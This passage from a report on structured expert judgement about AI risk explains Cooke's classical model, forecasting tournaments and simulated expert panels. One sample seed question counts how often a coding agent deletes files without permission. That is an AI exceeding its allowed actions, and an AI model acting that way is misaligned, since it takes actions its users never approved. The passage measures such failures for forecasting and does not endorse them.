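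## How are experts weighted by measured accuracy?

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, tests experts on seed questions and gives more weight in the final answer to those who do well. Unlike training, it does not try to improve their judgment. The name refers to classical statistics, because Cooke treats each expert as a hypothesis to be tested against data. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels on subjects including volcanoes, nuclear accidents and option trading.

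### Scoring an expert

Every expert answers seed questions as well as target questions, which are the ones the organisers want answered. For each question, the expert gives three numbers. For example, an expert asked what percentage of hospitals with AI agents let the agents act as administrators might answer 10, 30 and 70. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10, an even chance that it is below 30, and a 5% chance that it is above 70.

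The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many seed questions, the true values should fall into the intervals in about those shares. The classical model measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones with the formula

*T* = 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the actual share of true values in an interval, *p* is the expected share, and Σ is the sum over the four intervals. An empty interval adds zero to the sum. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

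The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of *T*, which is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Organisers look it up in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below Ana's 5% points, four fall in each of her two middle intervals, and one falls above her 95% points. Her *T* is 0.89 and her accuracy is 0.83, which is the highest possible score with ten questions because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer interval. The corresponding counts for Ben are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fall outside his 90% ranges. His *T* is 15.0 and his accuracy is about 0.002.

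The model also scores informativeness, which is how far the expert's distribution departs from a background distribution. The background usually treats every value in the possible range as equally likely. The score is the relative entropy, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole range that each interval covers. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

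Informativeness depends on how the probability is spread within the range as well as on the range's width. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) points out that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the other panellists' answers. For quantities without natural limits, the background range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value anyone gives, including the true value if known, and is then extended by 10% at each end. One panellist with a very wide range can therefore raise everyone else's informativeness scores.

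### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness. If Ana's answers are typically like 30, 50 and 70, and Ben's like 40, 50 and 60, the result is as follows:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.0021 |
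| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Ben is twice as informative, but that does little to offset his low accuracy. Colson and Cooke report that in real panels, informativeness typically varies between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow.

The model usually also applies a cut-off and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below it. To choose the cut-off, the software tries each expert's accuracy in turn and keeps the value that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions, scoring the pool as if it were another expert. A cut-off between Ben's score and Ana's would give Ana all the weight. The cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, which is to ensure that experts who answer a long series of questions can expect the highest weight by stating what they really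 believe.

The pool is the weighted sum of the experts' distributions. If Ana sees a 10% chance that more than half of hospitals give agents administrator access and Ben sees a 60% chance, the weighted pool gives 10.2%, whereas equal weights would give 35%.

Organisers sometimes average the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% points instead, which is easier but can produce absurd results. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

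A variant weights each expert separately on each question, based on how informative their answer is. An expert who knows hospitals but not banks can then give wide ranges for banks, giving the other experts more weight on those questions.

The model works best for quantities. A version exists for the probabilities of single events, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more seed questions and that few studies have used it. They also advise against mixing the two formats. An AI panel using the model should therefore ask how many incidents will happen or how much money they will cost, rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

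### An example from the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage done by invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. Nobody knew the answers yet, but US government agencies later published them. The 41 target questions asked about the same quantities in 2025. They also asked what the quantities would have been in both years if ships had never brought the species in, which nobody can ever observe.

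All nine experts had good credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from less than 0.00000001 to 0.45. The performance-weighted pool gave two of them weights of 65% and 35%, and the other seven no weight. It scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for a pool with equal weights. The two pools had similar medians, but the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average. The performance-weighted estimate of the damage was about $138 million a year.

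### Does it beat equal weighting?

The score of 0.93 overstates the Great Lakes pool's performance, because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights. A fairer test scores the pool on questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran such a test on 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015. They set the weights with about 80% of each panel's seed questions, scored the pool on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A panel with ten questions, for example, has 45 possible splits into eight and two.

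Performance weighting had the higher combined score (accuracy times informativeness) in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand. That calculation assumes the panels were independent, which they may not have been, since eight of them assessed grants for children's health. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weighting scored higher in 42.

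The gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions of the 49 panels, the performance-weighted pools had an average accuracy of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weighting. In the 33-panel study, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted pools. This trade-off may suit a food agency that needs a usable range, but it might not suit a government preparing for the worst AI failures, because narrower distributions are more likely to leave out the extreme values it cares about most.

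Results also varied widely between panels. In a panel on errors by flight crews, the performance-weighted pool had a combined score more than seven times that of the equally weighted pool. In a panel on surgical procedures in San Diego, equal weighting did better no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights. Performance weighting had a larger advantage in panels whose best expert was accurate, presumably because it can only pick out good judgement that someone on the panel has. In one of the 45 early panels, on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every pool did badly.

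Performance weighting also seems to bring the pool's median closer to the truth, although the model doesn't reward this directly. Across the 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that an equally weighted average of the experts' medians was typically 58% further from the true value than the performance-weighted pool's median. Much of that difference came from averaging medians instead of whole distributions. Their figures imply a difference of only about 22% from an equally weighted pool of whole distributions. The comparison seems to use the same seed questions that set the weights, so the real advantage may be smaller still.

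Cooke and Goossens concede that no mathematical theorem proves that performance weighting must perform best, and they base their case for it on experience. That experience comes almost entirely from seed questions. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones. We therefore know that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, but we have very little direct evidence of how well they do on the questions the panels met to answer.

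### The critics and Cooke's replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the model performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this test and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

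Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so the two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the toss to be predicted is a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over all ten tosses, the combined forecast looks about 100 times worse than it is.

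The reply is a good one because the problem is general, even though the experts in the example are extreme. An expert who did badly on the removed question looks better without it, which biases the test against performance weighting. Holding back two questions out of ten should cause some of the same bias, so the bias can't explain why performance weighting won 26 of the 33 later comparisons. The bias may even explain part of the loss of accuracy.

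Clemen also asked whether the weighting gives experts a reason to be honest on each question, since the incentive applies only to a long series of answers. An expert could give nine ranges that are almost certain to contain the truth and one that is almost certain to miss, producing the expected one miss in ten. The very wide ranges would lower the expert's informativeness, but accuracy counts for more. Cooke responds that scoring each question separately also has a flaw. If an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, the total Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin.

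Researchers also disagree about what evidence should count. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke complained that a critical evaluation by Bolger and Rowe had not used the public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered, in the title of their reply, that only experimental evidence would settle the matter. The public data come from specialists working on real problems, which is a considerable strength. But nobody randomly assigned the panels to methods, and Cooke and his colleagues ran many of the studies and tests themselves.

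### Do experts really differ?

Equal weighting would be the natural choice if differences in experts' scores were just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they were by shuffling answers among the experts in each of 49 panels. For a panel of 15 experts with ten seed questions, for example, they created an imaginary expert by taking the first answer from a randomly chosen panellist, the second from another random draw, and so on. They did the same for 14 more imaginary experts, until they had assigned every answer, and ran the whole shuffle 1,000 times for each panel.

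Luck alone is unlikely to explain the differences in accuracy between experts. The average accuracy in the real panel was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of 49 cases, which would happen by luck less than once in five million times. It was above 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 cases, whereas luck would produce two or three.

This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. It doesn't disprove equal weighting, though Cooke and colleagues argue that it does because equal weighting assumes experts don't differ. Organisers can believe that experts differ and still use equal weights because they doubt that ten questions are enough to measure by how much.

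### How much can ten questions show?

Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that one expert's median is exactly right on four of them. That expert gets the lower accuracy score, 0.39 compared with 0.83, because the model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference between their scores should not be overinterpreted. But the weights depend directly on these scores, so if the two experts were equally informative, the one with the better medians would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

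The p-values are rough with so few questions, because the chi-square distribution is a good approximation only for large sets. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single seed question can change an expert's accuracy by a factor of three or more.

In a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the general method, but not any particular set of weights.

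In 13 to 15 of the 33 panels, depending on the model variant, one expert received all the weight, so the final answer was that person's alone. Cooke and Goossens reply that an expert with zero weight isn't necessarily worthless, since other experts may already have supplied the same knowledge, and a panel with spare experts can test how losing one changes the result. This argument makes sense for a narrow technical question on which everyone has similar knowledge. It is less convincing for AI failure modes that occur in one region, where an expert who gives poor ranges may be the only person who knows about a problem. Organisers should therefore still record the reasons and warnings of experts with zero weight.

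A bachelor's thesis by de Nooy (2025), *Cooke's Classical Model*, used data from 49 studies to see how the pool's accuracy changes when one expert or one question is removed. Accuracy was more stable in larger panels. Adding seed questions made it more stable under some weighting methods but showed no clear trend under others. Cooke originally suggested eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 target questions and at least a one-day workshop, a guideline they base on experience.

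### Could an AI risk panel use it?

The AI studies described earlier pooled their answers without weighting experts by accuracy. The nearest precedent in Cooke and Goossens's collection is a panel on information security, in which 13 experts answered ten seed questions. The performance-weighted pool was less accurate than the equally weighted one (0.71 against 0.80) but 70% more informative. This follows the pattern of the larger tests, although this panel used the same questions to set the weights and to score the pools.

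An AI panel would face practical difficulties. Most early studies took one to three months of one person's work, and the analyst has to understand the statistics well enough to explain them to the experts and the client. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to a large group and hoping that enough people reply, which rules out simply adding seed questions to a mass survey. Colson and Cooke report that experts in World Health Organization panels on foodborne disease did worse than experts in the 33 mostly in-person studies, possibly because the WHO experts took part remotely. A panel drawn from several continents would often have to work remotely too.

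Murray and colleagues' ransomware study would be a good place to start weighting experts by accuracy, because its experts already gave ranges for quantities such as the number of attackers. With a small panel like that, researchers could add 15 seed questions and work through them with each expert by video.

### Writing seed questions about AI failures

Good seed questions resemble the target questions and have answers that the experts can't look up. General-knowledge questions won't do, because Cooke's early research found that performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by two features: whether the answer already exists, and whether it comes from the same subject as the target or a neighbouring one. Suppose the target is the number of hospitals that will lose patient records to an AI agent in 2028. The four types might look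 like this:

| Subject | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer known to the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Same | How many hospitals will report such a loss in the first half of 2027? (most desirable) | How many did so last year, according to a regulator's unpublished file? (reasonable) |
| Neighbouring | In how many of 500 trials will the next version of a coding agent delete a file without permission? (reasonable) | In how many of 500 trials did the current version do so? (last resort) |

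Unpublished evaluation results are probably the easiest source of questions. A testing institute could ask experts, for example, in how many of 400 simulated conversations a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm. For caste bias, it could give a model 500 new questions whose right answer is "unknown" and ask experts how often the model picked a person instead. Such questions belong in the top row of the table if the target is a failure rate in tests. If the target is harm in the world, they are only neighbouring questions, because an expert may know how models behave in tests without knowing how people use them.

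Later incident counts are closer to real harm but harder to define. "How many chatbot incidents will there be next year?" is too vague. A usable question specifies the database, the category, the dates, the day of the count, and how duplicates are counted. Even then, the count depends on news coverage, so experts who understand journalism may predict it better than those who understand AI failures.

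A panel on space debris shows that questions can seem relevant without testing what experts know. The experts estimated how many tracked pieces of debris entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. They assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the experts had no relevant knowledge for the task. Annual counts of rare AI incidents could pose the same problem, so organisers should try their questions on one or two specialists first.

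The questions should also be as independent of one another as possible, because the accuracy test assumes independence. In a panel on how radioactive particles settle on the ground, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equally weighted pool's median, and the pool's accuracy was only 0.001. Ten questions about a single AI model could easily have the same problem. If the model turns out to be much less reliable than expected, an expert may be wrong ten times for one reason. Using several models, kinds of failure and sources of data would be better.

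Experts can score well on seed questions without knowing anything useful. Traders who estimated the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange scored 0.95 for accuracy, but their predictions were no better than a simple one based on historical averages. Organisers of an AI panel could run the same check by comparing experts' predictions with one that just extends last year's trend.

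Experts must not see the answers to the questions used to measure their accuracy. If the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator sit with each expert, in person or by video, while the expert responds. Experts can work alone if the answers don't exist yet. The panel's reading material must not contain the answers, and anyone who helps write the questions can't be counted among the experts whose judgements are used.

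### How a US-centred set favours some experts

The easiest data to find are in English and often concern the United States. The classical model can give a very large weight to an expert who knows that country or language only modestly better than the others.

Suppose a panel has two experts, one from Ohio and one from Kerala, who are equally good at judging AI failures in their own countries. Each expert's 90% ranges contain the true value for every question about their own country but for only half of the questions about the other. The organisers write eight questions about the United States and two about India, so the Ohio expert misses once and the Kerala expert misses four times. If the true values for the remaining questions fall about evenly above and below each expert's medians, their accuracy scores are about 0.68 and 0.10. If the experts are also equally informative, the Ohio expert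 gets 87% of the weight.

Using two American questions and eight Indian ones would reverse the weights, even though neither expert's knowledge had changed. The cut-off can make this effect worse by removing the lower-scoring expert altogether. If the target question concerns caste bias, a set of mostly American questions could give no weight to the expert who knows most about it.

Experts can avoid losing much weight by giving wider ranges on unfamiliar questions. The Kerala expert would then keep a good accuracy score and lose only some informativeness, which reduces weight much less than poor accuracy does. But most experts in Cooke's studies had low accuracy scores, so few would probably widen their ranges enough, though calibration training may help.

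Organisers should choose a mix of seed questions that suits the target question. For a question about harm worldwide, the seeds should come from the places where people use the systems, and for a question about India, most should be Indian. Where no public body records AI incidents, organisers can create the data themselves, for instance by testing a chatbot in Swahili or checking a sample of automated benefit decisions. They will need local specialists to write good questions, but those specialists cannot then serve on the panel, which is a real problem in countries that have few of them.

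Fifteen questions spread over five regions leave only three per region, too few to measure how well an expert judges any one region. The organisers can recalculate the weights five times, leaving out one region's questions each time. If leaving out the American questions, for example, changes which expert gets the most weight, the weights depend too much on where the questions came from. Equal weights are then the safer choice, and Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to them as long as the equally weighted pool is acceptably accurate.

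## How can judgements be checked when the answer is not yet known?

Performance weights are calculated from known outcomes, but the outcomes of the most serious failure modes may not be known for decades, if ever. Some can't be observed even in principle. If a government bans a type of AI agent and no disaster follows, nobody can find out whether one would have happened without the ban.

Promising to pay experts for accuracy doesn't help much either. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that experts forecasting a global catastrophe can only enjoy the money if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so their most profitable forecast is a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

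Organisers rely on indirect evidence. They can score experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, ask experts to predict one another's answers, or test the whole procedure on quantities they can look up.

### Does near-term accuracy carry over?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some over the next few years and others as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

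Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

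The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A panel on AI failures would face the same difficulty, because someone who gives every disaster a near-zero chance will have an excellent record until one happens.

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. That favours the experts, but all four results reflect the same fast progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Participants didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected machines that remove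 carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually captured.

The XPT also allowed a test of whether forecasters who were more accurate on near-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Near-term accuracy did not help to choose between these figures, because its correlations with estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

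Accuracy may still be relevant to long-run risk. Few of the 38 questions concerned anything like an AI catastrophe, and the two sides of the debate often made the same near-term forecasts, in which case the outcome can't be used to judge which side is right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions.

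Organisers can look for questions on which the sides' forecasts differ. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose the worried group thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and the sceptics think it has a 10% chance. If it happens, the result favours the worried group by four to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptics by 90 to 60, or only 1.5 to one. We would learn more about long-run risk from a few questions like this than from dozens about the price of hydrogen.

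### What happened to LEAP's forecasts

LEAP, the monthly survey of prominent AI experts, published its first results in November 2025. Events have already overtaken several of its forecasts. Murphy and colleagues reported the first two in the table, and the others come from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
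|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI published an AI-produced solution in September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
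| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Events forecast at 20% should happen one time in five, so a single such event happening doesn't make the forecast wrong. The FrontierMath forecast is harder to defend, because AI passed the median expert's figure for 2030 more than four years early, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by that year.

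Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, looked back at 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

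Todd compares forecasts with events one at a time and doesn't calculate an overall score. Most of the misses also have the same cause, so we can't count them as separate failures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some researchers regard the misses as one large error, which later events may partly reverse. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from base rates works badly for AI.

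People who predict AI capabilities well may still misjudge their effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts of 2025 events by 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected about half the revenue that leading AI companies achieved, and they overestimated public concern about technology. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Organisers who want to test how well experts judge failure modes should therefore score them on harms and deployments as well as benchmarks.

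We can't work out how to correct a panel's risk estimates just from the direction of these errors. Experts who expect AI to improve more slowly than it does may underestimate the harm it could do, but they may also underestimate how much it will help defenders.

### Predicting what other experts will say

If organisers can't compare an answer with the truth, they can compare it with other people's answers. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, someone labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx expects to earn more by writing "lynx" if they think the other person won't recognise the species. On an AI panel, an expert who knows that a hiring system discriminates by caste would likewise expect to earn more by writing "discrimination", and the organisers would lose the detail they needed.

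Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to reduce this problem by using groups. The organisers divide the experts at random and pay each group more the closer its median is to the other group's. Since a median is often more accurate than one person's guess, experts may do best by giving their honest view. But this depends on what they think the other group knows. Suppose an engineer has inspected the national grid and thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI agent will cause a nationwide power cut by 2045. If the engineer thinks the other group has seen the same evidence, 30% is a good prediction of its median. But if that group has seen only news reports and will probably say 10%, an honest answer is likely to reduce the engineer's payment.

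Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts. They randomly assigned people to be paid regardless of accuracy, paid for matching the true outcomes, or paid for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. People paid for predicting the superforecasters made significantly more accurate forecasts than people paid regardless of accuracy. This is encouraging, but participants were predicting a group with a reputation for accuracy, not a group like themselves. Superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, so rewarding people for agreeing with them on that subject would have made the error worse.

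The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether AI companions will do lasting harm to children's development, and each also predicts how many will say yes. They all predict 15%, but 30% say yes. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

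- **Yes:** ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69
- **No:** ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the share of people who will give each answer. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than others do, so they should expect an honest answer to score well.

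A high score doesn't mean that an answer is true. If the 30 experts had all believed the same false rumour, they would have scored exactly as well. An expert who knows something the others don't can also score badly. If only one expert in 100 says yes and the group predicted that 3% would, that expert scores ln(0.01/0.03) = −1.10, even if yes is correct.

These schemes are also hard to explain to participants, who can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. After reviewing more than 25 of them, Lehmann finds the evidence sparse and weak and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Where checking the truth is possible but expensive, a simpler option is for an organiser to ask experts to predict the results of 100 AI safety tests, then run five chosen at random and pay for accuracy on those five. The experts don't know which five will count, so they have a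 reason to answer all 100 honestly.

In the XPT, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. It may be, but people whose views are close to the majority's may simply find the majority easier to predict.

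### When a predicted vote becomes a probability

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best described the previous years of AI. The average answer was 23%. The first version of the report wrongly presented this predicted share as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

Two experts can give the same answer to LEAP's question while disagreeing about AI:

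| | Chance of rapid progress | Panellists choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panellists choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 85% | 10% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The first expert thinks rapid progress is unlikely but trusts the panel to recognise it. The second thinks it is as likely as not but expects most panellists to deny it. The best answer also depends on how it is scored. If the organisers used absolute error instead of squared error, the first expert should answer 10%, because they see a four-in-five chance that the share will be 10%.

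titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, doubts that many respondents reasoned this way in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panellists' answers.

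That is a good reason to ask experts what they expect the panel to say, but not to leave out what they themselves believe about AI. titotal suggests asking both. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its main findings don't depend on it. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, which readers are especially likely to quote.

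### Testing a panel made of language models

Organisers can repeat an elicitation 50 times with language models while changing the evidence, which human experts won't do. *Scalable Delphi* replaces the panellists and the mediator with language models. Five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, each give an estimate with reasons, read an anonymous summary, and revise their estimate.

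The researchers tested these panels on quantities with known answers. They took three benchmarks of hacking ability, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining agents. The panellists' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

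This test used a single round, so it doesn't show that exchanging reasons improves the estimates. It also mostly measures the models' knowledge of other AI systems. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. We would expect this if the panel guessed near the average of the scores it was shown, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark barely helped. It is useful to know which AI agent is better at hacking, but estimating how many hospitals will be attacked requires much more.

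The second test was whether the panels responded to new evidence. The researchers repeated a 2019 study in which specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28% when the researchers added observations published after that study. No change would have been suspicious, but we can't tell from this result whether the estimates changed by the right amount.

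Rerunning a panel can also reveal a badly worded question. In a repeat of Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, the simulated panels gave oddly low figures for the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the amount they pay is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had started from $165,000, the average over all victims, instead of the $550,000 paid by those who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Organisers could use a simulated panel to find ambiguities before taking up human experts' time.

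### Simulated experts in the cybercrime models

Simulated experts can be compared with human experts in only one of Murray and colleagues' nine cybercrime models, the one for ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply through the model, and the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

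A close match on each probability therefore doesn't guarantee one on the final answer. The human estimates could be wrong too, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk.

One test checked whether simulated experts' risk estimates were consistent, without using humans or known outcomes. The researchers told them that an AI model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The experts' estimates should therefore never have fallen as the tasks became harder, but sometimes they did. Checks like this can reveal inconsistent answers, but they can't show that consistent answers are correct.

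Another check is to change the format of a question. According to a comment on the XPT's announcement, people in a public survey run alongside the tournament gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in...") instead of a percentage. A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that experts would probably be less affected. That seems likely, but an organiser could test it by randomly giving half the panel each format.

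### Do personas add regional knowledge?

Neither *Scalable Delphi* nor the cybercrime project tested whether a language model can stand in for experts from a particular country, for example by answering as an Indian hospital manager when a panel has no members from India. The cyber personas in *Scalable Delphi* differed by profession and way of reasoning, not by country or language.

Even those differences had little effect. In the ransomware comparison, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw the mediator's summary, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, but the second only to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than five experts. Murray and colleagues also found less disagreement among simulated experts than among humans,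 and warn that this may reflect a lack of diversity rather than genuine agreement.

A model may well know more about Indian hospitals than a panel of American engineers does, because its training data includes some writing about those hospitals. But the persona doesn't add that knowledge, and a model is unlikely to know about failures that nobody has written down. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten reports that when people ask a forecasting AI to adopt the view that AI will progress quickly, it raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what that view implies.

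Organisers could test a model's regional personas on questions with known local answers, such as how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice in Tamil. They should compare the model's answers with and without the persona, in English and in Tamil. If the persona makes no difference to accuracy, it shouldn't count towards the panel's regional diversity.

AI forecasters have improved quickly, so older results may understate what they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on a standard set of questions. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers still don't know how well AI forecasts long-term events, AI progress,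 or what would happen under a given condition. Many questions about AI failure modes involve all three.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, for conditional questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to see both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which they can't do with real policies. The game can test a forecaster's reasoning but not their knowledge of the world.

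### Risk forecasts that can be scored later

Organisers can also write risk questions that can be scored later. LEAP did this in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031.

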